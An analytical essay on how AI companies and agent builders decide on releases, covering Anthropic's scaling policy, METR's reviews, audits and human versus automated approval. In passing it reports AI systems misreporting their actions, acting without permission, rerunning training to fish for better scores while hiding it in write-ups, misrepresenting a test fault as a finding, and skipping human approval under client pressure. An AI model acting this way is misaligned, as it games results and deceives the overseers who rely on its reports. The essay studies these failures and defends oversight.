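Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since July 2026) sets out who handles a risk report. In-house experts assess the risks and write a draft. Other staff look for weaknesses in it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. Both are co-founders, so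 they have a lot to lose from a long delay.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, receive the report after the two executives have approved it. The executives need the approval of both bodies only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks. At least 200 employees get the full report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.

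Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, and they have 30 days to comment, so the company can act on a decision before any of them has published a view. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board's review, but has not committed to it. A full outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

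Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each release. For a model released in between, it publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. If the model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company also publishes a separate analysis of the model's risks. For a model used only inside the company, it publishes this analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks. An agent that helps build the next model could do serious harm before any customer sees it, whereas mistakes in ordinary software usually do little harm while only the company's own staff use it.

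The table compares the current policy with the version of October 2024.

| | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Capability report on how far a model is from a danger threshold | Risk report on all released models and the riskiest internal ones |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, plus the board and trust in some cases |
| If safeguards fall short | Don't train or deploy the model | Delay in certain competitive situations; otherwise weigh risks against benefits and explain |
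| Outside views | Expert input | Public review, compulsory in some cases |

The biggest change is in the third row. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe.

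This could be true, but every company can make the same argument about the others. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in building highly capable models, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and it does not. It does not promise to delay in a close race where some competitors lack strong safeguards, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

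### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a similar process. Staff write one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both and recommends whether to release the model, test it further or strengthen the safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can overrule the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

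OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. This is closer to a release gate than Anthropic's current policy is. But OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and judges that overall risk won't rise much.

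The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. If a model reaches a level, staff write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before an external launch. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, Google also reviews large-scale internal use.

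Under all three frameworks, the company that built the model judges whether it is safe enough. An advisory group makes it harder to ignore an objection, because someone has to overrule a written recommendation. But outsiders can only tell that a recommendation was overruled if the company publishes it.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If the model had crossed that threshold, the policy then in force would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that level of capability was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

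Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests, so high scores could no longer show how far it was from the threshold, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as those who put it at 1%.

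Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. Anthropic had also told employees in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model met the threshold. One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, yet Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected to this claim in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it.

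METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. The people who decided to release the model didn't have that evidence.

Anthropic did take one sensible precaution. It had promised a sabotage risk report for any new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so a wrong answer to the survey question would do less damage. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, a few days after the model's *System Card* (2026). In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the release but thought that Anthropic's system for making such decisions had broken down and that every other company's system was worse.

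### Slightly less than twice as fast

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the threshold. The current policy has a company-wide threshold for automated research, which can be met in two ways. The first is that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI capabilities improve at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. For the second, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and likely that the trend will lead to even faster acceleration.

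Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which a year of normal progress brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement in all. At double the rate, the improvement in a year would be about 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Making each researcher twice as productive might not double the rate, because computing power still limits how fast experiments can run.

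Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it again on July 8. Under the July wording, the threshold isn't met if AI offsets a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays constant. The clarification is reasonable and Anthropic recorded it publicly, but it came one week before July 15, the date for which the August risk report assessed the company's models. Anthropic should explain the timing, as a product team would have to if it changed its release gate that close to an important test.

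In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident of this than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic was less confident still. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

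In Anthropic's example, a rate of 1.97 would give a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of 81-fold. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell these apart. This is like an agent scoring 94.9% at a 95% gate, except that Anthropic couldn't run more trials.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR mainly objected that the public wording made a close call look clearer than it was.

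METR also studied Anthropic's pace up to October. Most of the team thought that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. An index that combines many benchmarks gave an estimate of 1.9 times as fast, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

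Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on the baseline. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace. If the pace doubled and the other 20% of the increase would have happened anyway, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, and the speed-up from AI alone would be 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic could therefore be over the threshold compared with the old pace but under it compared with the pace expected today without AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that the threshold had been crossed.

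### A threshold met in advance

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day before the filing, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain of this. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic was judging a single model in the system card and the direction of its research in the filing.

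Counting expected acceleration makes sense because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof will find out late. On November 2, Anthropic added to the filing that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

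Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop a release. Anthropic plans to respond by pursuing ambitious security projects, keeping records of all critical AI development, and testing alignment more systematically. It also wants its staff to become better at getting around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive, but does not promise to adopt them alone.

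It isn't clear whether the November decision makes a full outside review compulsory. The rule requiring one applies when a heavily redacted report covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says that its current models haven't. Its plans for this stage include outside review of risk reports by at least one disinterested expert, so some review should follow anyway. But the detailed rules on access and timing might not apply until a particular model crosses the threshold.

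### What METR was allowed to see

METR has examined Anthropic's decisions more closely than any other outside group, though its access has varied a lot. METR (2026) did an unpaid preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. A month and a half later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report for METR. The longest investigation led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

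| Subject | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | The report, internal documents and answers to questions | Could veto publication |
| Mythos 5.1 before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 business days with the model | Could edit the text, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment, August report | The internal report only | Could veto or redact |
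| Pace of research, to October | Eleven weeks of internal data and staff interviews | Could redact |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the reviews of the February report and of misalignment. From the last review, however, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could describe in general terms what was missing but couldn't show it. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

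Publishing the redacted details could worsen the problem that METR was studying if they would help competitors speed up. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from secrecy, and readers can't tell which reason explains a given redaction. One solution would be to let a second reviewer see the same evidence and publish a separate verdict. Anthropic allows for more than one reviewer, though it may give each a different part of a report.

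Timing is the more serious limitation. Of these four pieces of work, only the assessment of Mythos 5.1 was designed to inform a release, and METR had 10 business days to test that model. During the eleven-week investigation, METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so the investigation was better suited to judging the company's direction than to deciding whether to release a particular version.

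### The dispute over speed

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI by early October 2026. He called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Robinson was in a good position to see how evidence reached the launch reports. But he is one person, and claims about a whole company's culture, both his and OpenAI's in reply, are hard to check. The most useful evidence would be a record of how often safety staff asked for more time before a launch, how often they got it, and what they found, but no such record is public.

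In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes misreported its actions and went ahead without permission. Neither fault is one of the three capabilities tracked in the 2025 framework, so the company appears to have used judgement beyond its formal thresholds. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes accept a costly delay, but not that staff had enough time to evaluate the models it did release.

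In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

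The pause on releases and the delay in training address different risks. Withholding a model from the public prevents customers from misusing it, but the company can still use it to build the next one. Delaying training slows that process, but the AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and other companies keep training models. The delay may still be worthwhile if the security and alignment work makes the next model safer.

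The 14-day wait is the closest of these measures to a gradual rollout. It gives staff time to find problems in a new model before the model starts to influence its successor. Whether two weeks is enough depends on how staff use them. An automated test suite can run in hours, but Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause of one bug that had shipped in Claude Code.

Anthropic will also have to decide when the filters are good enough to resume releases. One possible criterion, already in its policy, is that its own testers should find more ways around the safeguards than its bug bounty participants do. Meeting this criterion would show that the company is good at finding weaknesses, but Anthropic would still need to limit how many serious ones may remain. It should set that limit before the next round of testing, as with any release gate.

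### What outside auditors could check

Outside checks may soon become more common. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline follows from a voluntary accord with the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

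An auditor with access to company records could check a good deal, but some of the most important questions would remain open.

| Question | What an auditor could examine | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company test the version it released? | Version records and test logs | Whether the tests could reveal the danger |
| Did the right people approve it? | Dated approvals and written objections | Whether they judged well |
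| Do the safeguards work? | Configuration, monitoring and simulated attacks | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Has AI doubled the pace of research? | Past measurements and calculations | The right baseline, and forecasts of future models |

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found problems with both the procedure and the substance of its evaluations. It had completed one set three days late, which any auditor could establish from the dates. Some evaluations had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it make several attempts. This matters more than the delay, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, but noticing the omission takes someone who knows how to test models.

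Anthropic's current policy already provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. Anthropic specifies that this review won't cover whether the outcomes were good. If auditors under the accord work the same way, they could confirm that the company surveyed 16 employees and that the right executives saw the results, but they would have no reason to object that the lowest answer on the survey was "below 50%".

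The auditors' independence will also matter, because the companies will hire them. Companies hire their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to established standards, which AI auditors don't yet have. For its own outside reviews, Anthropic rules out organisations with a financial interest in the company, and says that reviewers' income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it. Few groups have both that independence and the expertise to test the most capable models, and six companies will be looking for them at once.

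## What people still do, and what has been handed to AI

At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives decide on releases after staff write formal reports. Most companies that run agents have no such procedure, and information about how they work comes mainly from interviews and surveys.

### What companies reported in 2025

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the 86 of 306 valid survey responses that concerned agents in production or in a pilot.

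In one survey, 31 people answered a question about their evaluation methods, and they could choose more than one. Of these, 74% (about 23 people) used human evaluation, 52% used AI judges and 42% used rules written in code. The paper's abstract describes the 74% as people who "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the data don't show that, because none of them said whether it was their main method. With so few answers, the 95% interval for the 74% runs from about 57% to 86%.

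The category is also very broad. It includes experts who check test results, as well as users and operators who check the agent's work after release. In one company, an agent suggests how to fix a failing service and engineers carry out the fix. A company could report this kind of check on each action even if nobody reads a transcript before a new version ships. Such checks are common. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

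Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected results) and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built their own, four of them from existing material such as support tickets and logs. Some teams in regulated fields had no public data and spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team customised its agent so heavily for each client that one benchmark couldn't cover every client.

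Every interviewed team that used an AI judge combined it with human review. On some teams, the judge gave each answer a confidence score, and experts checked the low-confidence answers plus a random sample of the rest, which can catch errors the judge made with high confidence.

Pan and colleagues recruited many of their participants through their own professional networks and warn against using the figures to estimate how common each practice is. The figures are also about a year old, from when teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Teams may have handed more of the work to AI since then.

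### From 75% to 56% in a month

In a more recent survey, from July and August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked its readers and panel members whether their companies let some changes go into production on automated evaluation results alone, with no human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a sharp fall in the share that do among companies that use autonomous agents.

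| Answer | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Allow this already, or plan to within a year | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval | 20% | 42% |
| Allow or plan it, among people with the final say on AI purchases | 88% | 61% |

The 56% combines the 32% of respondents who already allowed such changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% who were still building the systems for it. The question also concerned agents that deploy code or system changes, which only partly overlaps with releasing a new version of an agent.

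The 19-point fall is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. August's survey had 140 respondents, or about 118 after excluding those whose companies had no autonomous agents. With a sample that size, the fall would be statistically significant even if July's figure came from only about 35 people. If the two samples were the same size, the 95% interval for the fall would run from 7 to 31 points.

But that calculation assumes random samples, and these were two separate groups of people who chose to take part. August's group included more people with the final say on purchases. Because the share also fell among those people, Plumb sees a meaningful shift within the surveyed organisations. That comparison rules out only the difference in purchasing authority as an explanation. Over the same month, the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. Companies rarely change their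 tools and their plans for the next year that quickly, so it seems more likely that the two surveys reached different kinds of companies. Surveying the same companies again would help to show whether their plans had changed.

Among companies that test before deployment, 61% said that an agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers at least once in the previous year. That is a good reason to be cautious about automatic approval, although the figure doesn't show how often each company's releases failed or how many of the failed versions a person had also approved.

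### Grading and summarising

Teams have handed grading to AI more fully than any other task, although AI judges make enough mistakes that people have to keep checking them. Teams could hand over summarising transcripts next, so that a release owner can read two pages instead of 200 conversations. A good summary has to pick out the few things that matter for the decision.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could identify which of a coding agent's choices the user should check, such as a clean-up step that risks deleting data the user wanted to keep. They took real sessions in which the user later objected to a choice the agent had made, and showed eight models only the part of each session before the objection. The best score was 0.51 out of 1. The researchers then used software to sort the record into what the user asked for, what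 the agent did and what it replied. This raised the score for seven of the eight models, by up to 0.10, but the best score was still only 0.52.

A summary that misses many of the important choices can still help a reviewer decide where to start, but it can't replace reading a sample of transcripts. The study compared the models' answers with labels that people had checked. Its only evidence on whether such help makes reviewers better is five worked examples.

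Epoch AI, a research group, has tested whether models can do its staff's work. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

When GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, it set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A release owner who relied on a report like that might reject a good version because of a fault in the test.

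Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

Epoch has already partly automated the making of basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. An editor can check a chart at a glance, but checking a summary of 200 conversations means going back to the conversations, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

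### Finding causes and testing fixes

Zheng and colleagues found that AI models still often fail to identify the step at which a run went wrong. Models do much better when they can try a fix and measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small models. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and checked the result on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve the results.

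In that study, a benchmark measured whether a fix had worked, so the agents didn't need good judgement to tell. A product team with a reliable regression suite is in a similar position.

An agent may raise its score without fixing anything. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better training technique. When progress stalled, both models reran almost identical training runs until luck produced a better score. One wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and the other model's didn't mention them. The researchers had to check every result by hand.

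People also rerun tests until they get the answer they want. In both cases, the software should record every run automatically, and whoever made the fix, person or AI, should not run the final test or write the report on it.

### Recommending a release

No published study appears to have given an AI model the full evidence on a series of releases and compared its recommendations with what happened. The closest evidence is about research proposals, where people also have to choose between options before knowing how they will turn out.

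*IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared them with the papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals lower. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for the expected chance of success. Similarly, an AI's recommendation to release an agent could be better written than it is reasoned.

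This evidence is indirect, since the agents wrote proposals instead of judging them. It may also understate how well AI would do this job, because a release recommendation starts from test results and a research proposal has none. If scores on the refund tasks clearly drop, a model needs little taste to recommend a hold. It needs more taste when a version resolves more conversations but seems pushy, and that is when a release owner would most want advice.

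### Deciding what is safe to ship

*Trains but Doesn't Learn* (Ding and Zhan, 2026) comes closest to testing the decision itself. Its agents did the job of an engineer who customises a model for a client. They had to work out what the client wanted, plan the training, determine whether the model had improved, and send it to a person for approval before deployment. Two human engineers did similar jobs with the help of an AI coding assistant. The table shows how often the agents and the engineers failed a check on a step that requires judgement.

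| Who did the work | Judgement checks failed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Engineer B with assistant | 11 of 120 (9%) |
| Engineer A with assistant | 7 of 120 (6%) |

The engineers did better than every agent, but the comparison is rough. They worked on an earlier set of jobs with five judgement steps instead of four, and one person decided what counted as correct. There were too few checks for the difference between Gemini's 10% and Engineer B's 9% to be meaningful. Both engineers also had AI help, so the results don't show how people would do alone.

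Every model the agents delivered had improved, and in all 38 jobs that counted, the model met the client's accuracy target. However, 31 of the deliveries broke the documented handover rules, for example because the cost report or model documentation was in the wrong format. Code can check most of those rules, so a person would add little by checking them.

Ding and Zhan also tested whether agents would skip human approval when the client asked them to. Three older, cheaper models always sought approval when there was no pressure. They did so 96% of the time when the client mentioned a board meeting the next morning, 73% when the client said the chief technology officer had already agreed, and 47% when the client said most of the budget was already spent. Three newer models sought approval in all 360 trials. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 1%, and the trials tested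 a single decision instead of a whole job.

The researchers recommend a gate that no agent can bypass, however well it behaves in tests. After a person approves a version, a separate service issues a digital token that works once, and only for that exact model and its test results. The deployment system rejects any release without a valid token, including one from a human engineer in a hurry. If an agent retrains the model after approval, the token stops working.

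### The case for automating more

Careful human review takes more time than most teams have. Meta's data-analysis agent, described earlier, was run on benchmarks about 11 times a day. If each run tested a new version, and someone read 30 transcripts per version at four minutes each, the reading would take 22 hours a day. A team in that position either releases less often or reads fewer transcripts, and a fix for a harmful bug has to wait for review along with every other change.

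Reviewers also get tired. Someone who has read 29 polite, correct refund conversations may skim the thirtieth. An AI judge doesn't get tired, and the team can measure its error rates, which few teams do for their human approvers.

People who approve releases are also under pressure from deadlines, targets and bosses. People at OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o after their own testers had expressed doubts. A rule set in advance might have blocked that release, but only if it had included a test for flattery.

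### The case for keeping a person

If AI does every step, one mistake can pass through all of them. Suppose a refund agent tells customers that their money is on its way when it isn't. If the AI judge accepts the claim as true, the AI summary reports no problems with refunds, and the AI recommendation is to ship. Using several models helps less than it should, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Better models may not solve this either. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work.

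A person or a short script could find the missing refunds by checking the payments database. Catching this kind of error takes evidence that doesn't come from the agent or from another model's reading of it. A human approver who sees only the AI summary can't see what the AI missed. The strongest reason to involve people is that they may notice something nobody thought to check, but only if they read transcripts or use the agent.

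Accountability is a separate reason to keep people involved in release decisions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company can't pass the blame to its software, so someone there has to be able to explain why a version was released. That person doesn't have to approve every version, because a manager who sets the rules for automatic releases can answer for those rules.

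Some decisions, such as how hard a shop should push store credit, depend on what the company wants. An AI model could apply a written policy, but someone with authority over refunds has to choose it.

Keeping a person in the process achieves little if approval becomes a formality. After an AI has made 50 correct recommendations in a row, approvers are likely to just click "approve" on the next one. Asking them to record their own verdict before they see the recommendation makes this less likely. A team can also test its approvers by occasionally submitting a version with a known serious fault, while making sure that version can't reach customers. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that their screeners check. If the approvers miss most of the planted faults, the approval step is giving the team false confidence.

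### Where ordinary software already ships without approval

Many software companies practise *continuous deployment*, in which every change that passes the automated tests goes to users without anyone approving the release. But a colleague has usually reviewed the code, engineers wrote the tests and set the limits for automatic rollback, and someone is on call to respond to alarms. Responsible software development therefore doesn't generally require a person to approve each release, and anyone who wants that for agents has to explain how agents differ from other software.

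The practice works for conventional software because most serious faults show up quickly as errors or slow responses, and a rollback usually repairs the damage. Only some changes to agents meet these conditions.

| Change to a support agent | Reasonable approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers about delivery status | Gate alone, with gradual rollout and automatic rollback | Code can compare each answer with the order record, and the agent changes nothing |
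| A new underlying model | Gate, then a person who has read transcripts | Many behaviours change at once, some of them untested |
| Permission to issue refunds without staff | The person responsible for refunds | A rollback won't recover the money |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its risk. The limit on the length of Claude Code's replies was a small edit, but it lowered quality. Human approval didn't prevent its release, because earlier tests had shown no problem. A slower rollout with a comparison group would have been more likely to reveal the drop than another person's approval.

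A team can use its own records to decide when a type of change no longer needs a person's approval. It would count how often approvers stopped a version that had passed the gate, and how often further testing proved them right. If approvers found no real fault in 100 such changes, they would probably find one in fewer than 3% of future changes of that type. For delivery-status answers, waiting for approval would probably do more harm than those faults. For refunds, a 3% chance of a serious fault is a good reason to keep requiring a person's approval, provided the planted faults show that the approver would notice it.
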